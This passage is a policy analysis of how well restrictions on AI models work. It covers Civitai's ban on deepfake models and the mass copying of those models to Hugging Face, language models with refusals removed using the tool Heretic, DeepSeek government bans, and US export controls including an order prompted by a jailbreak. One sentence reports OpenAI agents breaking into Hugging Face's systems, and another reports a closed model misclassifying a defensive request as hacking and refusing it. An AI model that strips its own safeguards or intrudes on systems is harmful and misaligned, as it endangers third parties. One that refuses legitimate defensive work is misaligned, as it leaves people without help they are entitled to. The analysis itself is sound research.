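Civitai already had rules against sexual images of real people, but it didn't enforce them consistently. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 public requests in which Civitai users offered payment for models or images. It confirmed that 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, and 24 of those included example images that Civitai had rated as adult.

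The stricter ban came in May 2025, after a credit-card processor decided to stop serving Civitai, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper people making such images, at least for a while. 404 Media also reported that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, changed its policies under similar pressure.

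Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Their figure is higher than the Oxford count partly because users had kept uploading models. In December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month, which would bring the total to about 46,000 by May. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites another count, which flagged 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai files as targeting real people.

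### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the files, and users copied them in that time. They organised on Discord, a chat service, and shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies dull names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model's new address. Using the Zurich researchers' list, 404 Media found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

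That is about a tenth of the 50,000, but the effect on users was probably smaller than a 90% cut. In the Oxford data, the 100 most downloaded celebrity models were 0.3% of the total but received almost 10% of downloads. If users saved the popular models first, a tenth of the models could meet much more than a tenth of the demand. The 5,000 is also a minimum, because it leaves out private copies and models on other sites.

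Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford had found fewer than 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face. The increase from 200 to 5,000 can't be used to measure displacement because the two counts used methods that differ too much. The Oxford team searched by model name and ignored models with few downloads, so they would have missed a file called "Test model".

Later studies show that the copies lasted. *Monet* (2026) examined CivArchive, a site that preserves models removed from hubs. The site's links for 2,099 models tailored to harmful uses led to 3,820 files on Hugging Face. Most of the files' pages had no meaningful description, which makes them hard to notice for a hub that relies heavily on user reports. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, so a hub that followed the archive's links could find many of the files quickly.

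*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan board where people request sexual images. Almost all the sexual image models that users shared there came through one archive, and 63% of those had been deleted from their original site at least once. This figure can't show what share of deleted models survive, because people share links that work, so a model that disappeared completely would not be in the sample.

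*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that searches of Civitai and Hugging Face after the ban, using terms associated with abusive images, returned more than 29,000 results. The terms included "realistic" and "girl", so the results surely included many harmless models, and there is no earlier search with the same terms for comparison. A study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covered in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, also found tools for sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face in 2026.

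Nobody has published how many people were making deepfakes before and after May 2025, which is the figure that matters most. Civitai had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Many of them would never have joined a Discord channel to find a deleted file, so the ban may well have reduced casual use, while determined users had to spend longer searching.

### Language models with refusals removed

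The available counts of altered language models measure supply. The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The firm searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with such models, checked the uploads of 15 known producers, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471 original models whose makers had removed the refusals and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. No human checked the classifications, and the search would have missed models whose names didn't suggest they had been altered.

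Earlier researchers counted more such models than the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 in 2025, and Lin and colleagues identified 11,000 by training a program on a small set of known examples. Much of the difference may come from whether the researchers counted repackaged versions, since adding the compressed copies to the 10a Labs originals gives 11,635. The lower count doesn't mean that the supply shrank.

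Production of models with their refusals removed rose sharply after November 2025, when people began using Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. Producers had been making about 89 original models a month, and over the next four and a half months they made about 338 a month. Heretic accounted for 54% of the new models in early 2026.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, claims much larger totals. According to Digital Today, he says people have used the tool to make over 3,500 models, which have been downloaded more than 13 million times in total. 10a Labs found only about 1,500 originals made with any method between November and early March, so his model count would require very fast growth in the spring or a looser definition of a model. His download total is no more reliable than other download counts.

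Hugging Face has removed at least one large source of copies, the account Triangle104, though the reason isn't public. The account had published 936 of the compressed models, 11% of the total, and disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data. A count of the remaining copies would have helped show the effect of the removal, but 10a Labs says only that the models persist as copies elsewhere.

The firm also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. About 30 new programs appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month in late 2025. This growth began months before Heretic increased the supply of altered models, around the time that Ollama, a service for downloading and running a model with one command, had matured. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that use depends more on how easy the models are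 to run than on how many are available. If so, making altered models harder to install could reduce their use even while the files remain online.

### What carries over to AI weights

The Tornado Cash result probably overstates what a similar restriction would do to an open-weight model. When people leave a mixer, it becomes less private for everyone who stays, which gives them a reason to leave too. A downloaded model doesn't get worse when other people delete their copies. Users can also switch to a new model more easily than to a new mixer, because the model is fully useful to the first person who downloads it, while the mixer offers little privacy until many people have made deposits.

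Tornado Cash users also left a public trail, so an exchange could see that money had come out of the mixer and refuse it. A company that receives a phishing email or an exploit usually can't tell which model helped write it, so the attacker faces no comparable risk. The lack of a trail is also why the evidence on AI models is so much weaker.

Unlike OFAC's action, removing a model from a hub does not threaten individual users with penalties. To achieve a fall as large as the one in 2022, a government might have to make using the model illegal, and it would then struggle to detect violations on private machines.

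The mixer and a large open-weight model are most alike in their need for intermediaries. Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the sanction and that firms further from the users cooperated less, but one willing builder was enough to keep the mixer running. Inference providers play a similar role for a model as large as GLM-5.3, and a single provider in another country might be willing to take the business that the others gave up.

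About 41% of the models in the 10a Labs data have 3 to 8 billion parameters, few enough that people can run them on a good laptop without needing a company to host them. GLM-5 is roughly a hundred times as large, so restrictions on companies should affect more of the people who want to use it.

Size also affects how easily people can replace a deleted file. Someone who loses a deepfake LoRA can make another in 15 minutes from photos on the internet. Very few organisations could retrain GLM-5.3, so deleting it would have a much larger effect, provided nobody had kept a copy. But Civitai's users saved thousands of files with only a few weeks' warning.

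## Use of DeepSeek after bans on government devices

In 2025, governments in Europe, Asia, Australia and North America banned the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from official devices. Italy and South Korea also restricted its app for the general public. The main aim was to keep data off servers in China. None of the orders described here was based on what DeepSeek's models could do, and several let agencies run the weights on their own machines. Worldwide downloads of the models grew about tenfold that year, but most of the people downloading them were probably never subject to a ban, so the growth is poor evidence that the bans failed.

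### What the orders banned and why

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app soon topped Apple's US download chart. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored user data in China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists 13 European countries where investigations followed.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, writing to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), cites the lack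 of clear information for users, the storage of data in China and DeepSeek's failure to appoint a representative in the EU.

Taiwan barred public-sector workers from using DeepSeek the next day. Chin, in *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says*, quotes the Ministry of Digital Affairs' concerns about "cross-border transmission, and information leakage". According to Taipei Times (2025), the ministry relied on 2019 rules on products that endanger national cyber security. The ministry says the rules also apply to public schools and state-owned enterprises.

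The head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs can issue security directions that all federal agencies must follow. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists directions on TikTok (2023), DeepSeek (4 February 2025) and Kaspersky (later that month). InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes the reasons for the DeepSeek direction, which were the company's "extensive collection of data" and a foreign government's power to demand that data.

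The Czech government banned DeepSeek from the state administration in July after its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning, according to the Associated Press's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025). Belgium's ban followed in September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system* (2025) describes it as preventive.

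The US had no single order banning DeepSeek from government devices. NASA and the Navy told employees not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Texas banned it from state government devices because of data collection and possible Chinese infiltration of critical infrastructure, according to OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). In Florida, the Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025) lists the data that DeepSeek captures, including users' keystroke patterns.

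Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer off its systems. High-Flyer is a hedge fund and reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

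| Date | Authority | Legal basis | Stated reason | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | NASA and US Navy | Internal instructions | National security | Employees |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Poor information for users, storage in China, no EU representative | DeepSeek's processing of data on people in Italy |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | 2019 rules on products that endanger cyber security | Data transfer abroad and leaks | Public sector, critical infrastructure, government-funded foundations |
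| 31 January 2025 | Governor of Texas | Governor's order | Data collection and infiltration | State government devices |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Protective Security Policy Framework | Data collection and foreign access to data | Federal systems and devices |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy commission | Recommendation that DeepSeek accepted | Failure to meet privacy law | New downloads of the app |
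| 9 July 2025 | Czech government | Decision after a warning under the Cyber Security Act | Chinese access to data, insecure app | State administration |
| 11 September 2025 | Belgium's minister for government modernisation | Ministerial circular | Risk to data sent to DeepSeek | Federal government services |
| December 2025 | US Congress | National Defense Authorization Act | The developer's ties to China | Defense Department systems |

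The Czech agency, NÚKIB, explained its reasons in the most detail. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) describes Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services. It also describes security flaws in the app, which used outdated encryption and sent some data unencrypted. Shortly after R1's launch, researchers had also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with over a million lines of logs, including users' chats. NÚKIB adds that the products censor topics such as the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, and it thinks China is highly likely to use them to spy on their users. The warning doesn't discuss what a criminal could do with the model.

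Christakis and Raj found similar reasons behind the national security bans they reviewed: access by Chinese intelligence, security flaws and pro-Beijing content. None of the bans in the table relied on a hazard finding like CAISI's on GLM-5.3. Open-weight models were much less capable of hacking in early 2025, so officials had less reason to look for such a hazard. A ban on government devices would also do little to stop attackers from using a model, because the attackers are unlikely to be civil servants.

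The governments could act quickly partly because they didn't have to test the model. Italy issued its order two days after its first letter, whereas CAISI took three weeks to assess GLM-5.2. An official who objects to where data goes can often find enough evidence in a privacy policy and the laws of the developer's country.

### The app, the interface and the weights

The name "DeepSeek" refers to several things that carry different risks to data. The app and website send whatever a user types to the company's servers. So does the API, which other companies use to build DeepSeek's models into their own products. NÚKIB warns that people using those products may not realise that their data is going to China. But an agency that runs the weights on its own server can keep its data there.

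NÚKIB's warning covers the app, the website and the API, but exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if an agency runs them locally and they can't communicate with the company's servers. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* and a ruling by the South Australian Government (2025) similarly exempt open-source models that run locally on a government system with suitable precautions.

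Taken literally, these exemptions may not cover any DeepSeek model. The Czech exemption requires the "entire source code" to be public, and the Australian ones require the entire codebase to be open to inspection. DeepSeek publishes its weights and the code for running them, but not everything it used in training. The three governments presumably meant to allow R1, since they otherwise had little reason to write an exemption. But a cautious agency lawyer could reasonably refuse to rely on one.

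Running a model locally also doesn't guarantee that data stays on the machine. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, a notice from the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, says that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless someone blocks them. Such requests come from the software running the weights, not the weights themselves, and are a particular risk if that software lets the model browse the web or run programs.

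It is less clear whether the bans should apply to DeepSeek models hosted by other companies. Computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told Congress that developers could get R1 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. An agency using that version would send its data to Microsoft, so the main reason for the bans would not apply. But Azure is not a government system, so the Australian exemptions would not clearly cover it.

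The Italian order restricts what DeepSeek does with personal data through its "service", so it doesn't cover weights that other people run. A hospital in Milan that ran R1 on its own computers, for example, would send DeepSeek no data. Taiwan's ministry also called DeepSeek a "service" and objected to data crossing borders, but its rules apply to products as well, so they might cover a local copy. Of the measures in the table, the US defence act covers weights most clearly, because it defines the banned technology by who developed it. It is less clear whether the act covers a derivative that an American company has trained further and renamed.

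### How South Korea restored the app

South Korea's suspension of the DeepSeek app ended after ten weeks because the company changed how it handled data. The app launched there in January 2025, and the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, soon began an inquiry. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while fixing its problems, and the company agreed, according to Fortune (2025). The app disappeared from local app stores on the evening of 15 February.

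The suspension applied only to new downloads. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that the commission advised people who already had the app or used the website not to enter personal information. Anyone who had installed the app in its first month could therefore keep sending data to China throughout the suspension.

In April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to companies in China and the US without consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, according to a Reuters report republished by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and did not say how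 DeepSeek destroyed data or whom users could contact about it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek also claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but had not checked users' ages when they registered.

The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would have the same force as an official correction order, and the company would have to report on its progress, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

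Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, with a section on Korean law, and let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used for training. But Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the commission could not yet verify that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted. The commission closed the case in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025).

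Privacy law succeeded in making the company stop one improper transfer and give users new choices. But the company's new policy still named three recipients of personal data in China, so a ministry worried about Chinese intelligence would have had almost as much reason to keep the app off its devices after April as before. Christakis and Raj list South Korea among the countries that banned DeepSeek on government devices.

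The Italian ban was still in force a year after the Garante imposed it. Christakis and Raj attribute the different outcomes in Italy and South Korea to DeepSeek's commercial interests and the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, among other things. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market. The South Korean commission's chairman said in March 2025 that the company considered the Korean market important and would try to comply with the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025).

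The Korean commission also had the advantage of dealing with a hosted service, so DeepSeek's block on transfers to Volcano applied to every user of the app at once.

### What the growth figures measure

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, found that downloads of the company's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January, a figure cited by the National Law Review. Christakis and Raj put the increase at 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Downloads started from a low level because few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before R1.

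These figures count model downloads, whereas the bans mainly covered the app and other services that send data to DeepSeek. An Australian state agency that stopped using the app and installed R1 on its own server, which its government's exemption seems intended to allow, would have obeyed the ban while adding to the growth in downloads.

The growth was also worldwide, while each ban covered a small group of people. Suppose a ban reduces the number of officials using the app in one country from 2,000 to 100, a 95% cut. If users worldwide rise from 10 million to 106 million over the same period, global use still grows by 960%. The growth figure would be almost the same if all 2,000 officials had ignored the ban.

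Chinese models processed about 61% of the text that passed through the OpenRouter marketplace by mid-2026, according to the National Law Review, but this figure is a poor measure of the bans' effect. It combines DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and others that most of the 2025 bans didn't name. It also counts text rather than users, so a programmer who leaves an AI agent running overnight can count for more than hundreds of people asking short questions. It leaves out large companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic.

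No central source records all use of open models, so *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses download counts as one of several indicators. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for US developers. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on the site were based on Chinese models. Together with the OpenRouter share, these figures are strong evidence that Chinese models spread widely while the bans were in force. They don't show whether DeepSeek would have spread faster without the bans.

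Microsoft's research, as reported by Christakis and Raj, put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In several African countries it was between 11% and 18%. It stayed low in the West, which Christakis and Raj attribute to "regulatory friction".

That explanation may be partly right, since headlines about bans could have discouraged ordinary users and companies. But most Western countries restricted DeepSeek only for government staff and left everyone else free to install it. Another likely reason is competition from ChatGPT and its American rivals, which were well established in the West. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba. DeepSeek did best where it had the least American competition, and it would probably have done so without any bans.

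### Whether officials stopped using it

The bans were meant to protect government data, so the best evidence of whether they worked would be how much of that data still reaches DeepSeek. Governments can investigate this by listing the programs on their devices and checking network logs for connections to the company's servers. Some collected relevant information, but none appears to have published figures from before and after a ban.

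The Western Australian government told its agencies to remove DeepSeek and report their compliance by 19 February 2025 (WA Government, 2025). Victoria requires agencies that depart from its guideline to give written reasons to a senior official. Before its ban, Belgium asked federal services for full lists of the AI tools they used, which would make it easy to check a year later whether the services had removed DeepSeek.

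Personal phones are the most obvious gap in the bans. The South Australian ruling doesn't stop officials from using DeepSeek on their own devices, but it forbids them to use it for government work or give it government information. Agencies that let staff access official data on personal phones must assess the risk. An official who finds the app blocked at work can still paste a document into it at home, and the agency probably won't notice. If officials switch to personal devices in this way, the data could be no safer, and their use wouldn't show up in a count of government devices.

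Government staff may also switch to another Chinese product. The Western Australian order expressly did not extend to other AI tools, so an agency could have replaced DeepSeek with a rival app that stored data in the same country. Australia moved towards a broader approach in October 2025, when, Cyber Daily reports, a new federal direction required agencies to remove all products on a deny list, which the government can extend without drafting a separate direction for each company. Products are listed because of foreign interference, espionage or sabotage risks, so a model whose only danger is that it is good at hacking might not qualify.

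Victoria's ban exempts law enforcement and regulatory work if agencies install DeepSeek on a separate device with no access to classified information and use an approved account, such as a shared mailbox. A few installations on government devices therefore wouldn't show that officials were ignoring the ban.

Without measurements, the bans can only be judged by their mechanism. An agency that manages its own phones can remove an app from them and block the company's servers, so a well-enforced ban should greatly reduce what those phones send to DeepSeek. Governments control most of what they need to achieve this modest aim, but they have no such control over people who want to use an open-weight model for attacks.

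### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that the US has been too slow to act in the past. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later created a programme to remove and replace it, providing $1.9 billion in 2020 and raising the total to about $5 billion in 2024.

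The committees describe a similar case with DJI, a Chinese company whose cheap drones became common among police departments, farmers and power grid operators. By the time the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, many American organisations already relied on DJI.

The Huawei case strongly supports deciding early. Removing a new app from government phones in February 2025 took very little work. If agencies had spent years building DeepSeek's interface into their systems, they would have had to find those connections, choose a replacement and test everything again. The Czech government had also stopped using products from the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2018, after an official warning.

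But $5 billion is a poor guide to the cost of removing Chinese AI models. Carriers had to buy new radios and send workers to towers, whereas a company can often switch models by changing a setting and checking that its product still works. Switching costs more if the company has fine-tuned the model on its own data, because it must then fine-tune the replacement too. The committees say replacing derivatives can take months, which is plausible for heavily customised systems, but they give no total cost.

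They also admit that a model is harder to trace than equipment. To find out how American companies used Chinese models, the committees requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their investigation began in April 2026 and took seven months. A purchasing officer who has to certify that a product contains no DeepSeek model would have far less time and no power to demand internal records.

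This difficulty is a reason to act early, since each new product that uses the model makes the search longer. It also weakens the case for a broad ban, because a company that doesn't know what is inside its software can't reliably comply. A ban on the app avoids most of this problem because the app carries DeepSeek's name and connects to its servers, while a derivative run locally under another name may do neither.

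The comparison is less useful for dangerous capabilities. If Huawei equipment lets a foreign government spy on a network, replacing the equipment removes that risk from the network. But if every American company deleted GLM-5.3, an attacker with a copy could still use it against them, and the companies would lose a tool that might help them find their own security flaws.

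## Export controls compared: Zhipu's listing and the order against Anthropic's models

The US has used export controls against AI developers in two different ways. In January 2025 it added Zhipu (now Z.ai), the developer of GLM-5.3, to the Entity List, but the company kept publishing open-weight models. In June 2026 it sent a letter to Anthropic, and two of Anthropic's models, among the most capable in the world, went offline the same day. Anthropic ran those models on its own service and had to obey American law, whereas Zhipu was in China and anyone could download its models.

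### What a listing forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Anyone who sends a listed company goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules needs a licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities* notes that the requirement for Zhipu also applies to re-exports, so a trader in Singapore would need a licence to send Zhipu an American server.

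The list restricts only what is sent to the company. An American who downloads GLM-5.3 receives files and sends Z.ai nothing that the rules cover, so the listing doesn't forbid the download. Hugging Face, an American company, used an earlier Z.ai model to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It first asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), Hugging Face then successfully used GLM-5.2, running on its own servers.

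A listing doesn't freeze a company's assets or ban payments to it, so an American can also pay for Z.ai's hosted service. But a programmer who pastes an employer's unpublished source code into the service is sending software to a listed company, and would probably need a licence. The National Law Review warns that how a business uses a Chinese model can itself put the business at risk of breaking export rules.

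Likewise, code that contributors post on a public site for anyone to use normally falls outside the rules, but sending it privately to Z.ai's engineers is an export.

Treasury sanctions are much broader than a listing. Full blocking sanctions, shown in the table for comparison, freeze a company's property and prohibit almost all dealings with it.

| What an American might do | Company on the Entity List | Company under full blocking sanctions |
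|---|---|---|
| Download its published weights | Allowed | Unclear |
| Pay for its hosted service | Allowed, with care over what the customer sends | Forbidden without a licence |
| Post code publicly that the company could use | Normally allowed | Probably allowed, unless it is a service to the company |
| Send it unpublished code | Needs a licence | Forbidden without a licence |
| Sell it a server | Needs a licence | Forbidden without a licence |

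A listed company might also try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule to extend listings to affiliates, but suspended it for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (BIS, 2025).

### Why published weights fall outside the export rules

US export rules exclude published software, meaning software that the public can get and redistribute without restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection for free access to information. GLM-5.2 easily fits the definition because it has an MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has a custom licence, so a lawyer would want to check whether its terms limit redistribution.

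The exclusion applies to American models too. Once a US developer has put a model's weights on a public hub without such limits, anyone can send a copy to a listed Chinese company without a licence. But Commerce wrote the exclusion and can narrow it, as it has already done for some 3D-printed gun files. It could make a similar exception for dangerous AI models, though that would raise the same free-speech objections as the encryption rules of the 1990s.

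The Biden administration tried to control model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. According to the National Law Review, it also covered models trained abroad if the data centre used American chips. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* says the rule left out open-weight models and closed models trained using fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

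A developer could therefore escape the control on weights by publishing them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exemption to the difficulty of containing weights once they are public. That difficulty is a good reason not to require a licence for each later copy, but a weaker reason to exempt the first publication, which a government could still prevent if the developer was within its jurisdiction.

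The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. A new rule formally removed the text, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The 1977 emergency law's exception for "informational materials" doesn't apply to Commerce's export rules, which rest on a 2018 statute. The exception would matter if the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese developer, because an American could then argue that downloading the developer's finished weights was still legal. The argument would be much weaker for a hosted service or a model made to order, because the Treasury's version of the exception protects material that already exists.

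### What Zhipu did after the listing

BIS listed Zhipu and nine related companies on 15 January 2025. In its announcement, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), BIS accuses them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The listing was based on what the Chinese military might gain from the companies' work, whereas the worry about GLM-5.3 is what anyone in the world could do with a copy.

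MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage business confidence and the company's work with foreign partners. The listing didn't stop Chinese investors. In March 2025 a group that included state-backed funds in Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) into Zhipu, and in January 2026 the company raised over $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. Being on the entity list may even have helped Zhipu raise state money by making it a symbol of Chinese self-reliance, though that is hard to establish.

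Zhipu also kept publishing model weights, with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

For most of 2025, the listing probably added little to the restrictions that every Chinese developer faced. It would most likely have slowed this work by causing a shortage of chips, but the US already barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on those chips in data centres outside China, and imports of chips to Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries rose sharply. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules.

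Zhipu's listing may have mattered more from January 2026, when Commerce began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Buyers had to screen out remote use by unauthorised parties, and the Federal Register text gives parties restricted under the export rules as an example. A Chinese cloud company with new H200s would therefore have had to turn Zhipu away but could have served an unlisted rival. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying the H200, so the practical difference could still have been small.

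Zhipu also adapted GLM-5 to run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that the company could do without American hardware.

Nobody can observe what Zhipu would have done without the listing, but Moonshot AI offers a rough comparison because it was not on the list when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and a month later Zhipu announced the stronger GLM-5.3. Zhipu would probably have fallen behind if the listing had crippled it. But the two companies differ in staff, money and strategy, and one pair of companies is a poor basis for estimating the listing's effect. The comparison could easily miss a delay of three or four months, which would have been useful to people fixing software before GLM-5.3 arrived.

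### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 had been public for three days when Commerce sent its letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the US. BIS calls this an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule.

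Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Commerce cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with hacking. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast on US–China technology policy, says that concern and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently triggered the order. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce didn't explain which military uses the models made possible, or why a rule about particular countries justified restricting foreigners from every country.

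Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply. According to the National Law Review, Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

The order cut off access far more effectively than any removal of an open-weight model, because users could not find copies elsewhere. How much harm it prevented is unclear. The government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, so outsiders have little basis for judging how serious the jailbreak was or whether criminals would have used it.

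### Whether using a model counts as an export

Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The main legal objection is that a person who uses a hosted model doesn't receive the model.

Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is called a deemed export. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review argues that a chat with Fable isn't one, because the user gets answers without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology was not a release.

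Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review counters with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Access therefore doesn't normally count as a release just because someone could extract part of the technology with difficulty.

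Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested in Lawfare that the government might instead treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology, such as one explaining how to build a restricted hacking tool. That approach fits the danger better, but it wouldn't obviously justify blocking all foreign users from all answers, especially if filters could catch the dangerous ones. The letter also named the models rather than any category of answers.

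A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. It also argued that the models are informational materials.

None of these objections applies to the transfer of unpublished weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights make up most of the working model. Commerce's authority over an American developer is therefore strongest just before the developer publishes a model and largely disappears afterwards. Commerce has no comparable opportunity to act against Z.ai, which trains and publishes its models from China.

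### The reported move to open models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order drove foreign customers towards models that Washington can't switch off. They say it was no coincidence that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, that the city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. GLM-5.2's weights, however, came out on 16 June.

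The timing of the announcements may have been a response to the order, but the announced models can't have been, because training and testing a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than four days. Z.ai presumably had the model ready and saw a good opportunity to advertise it.

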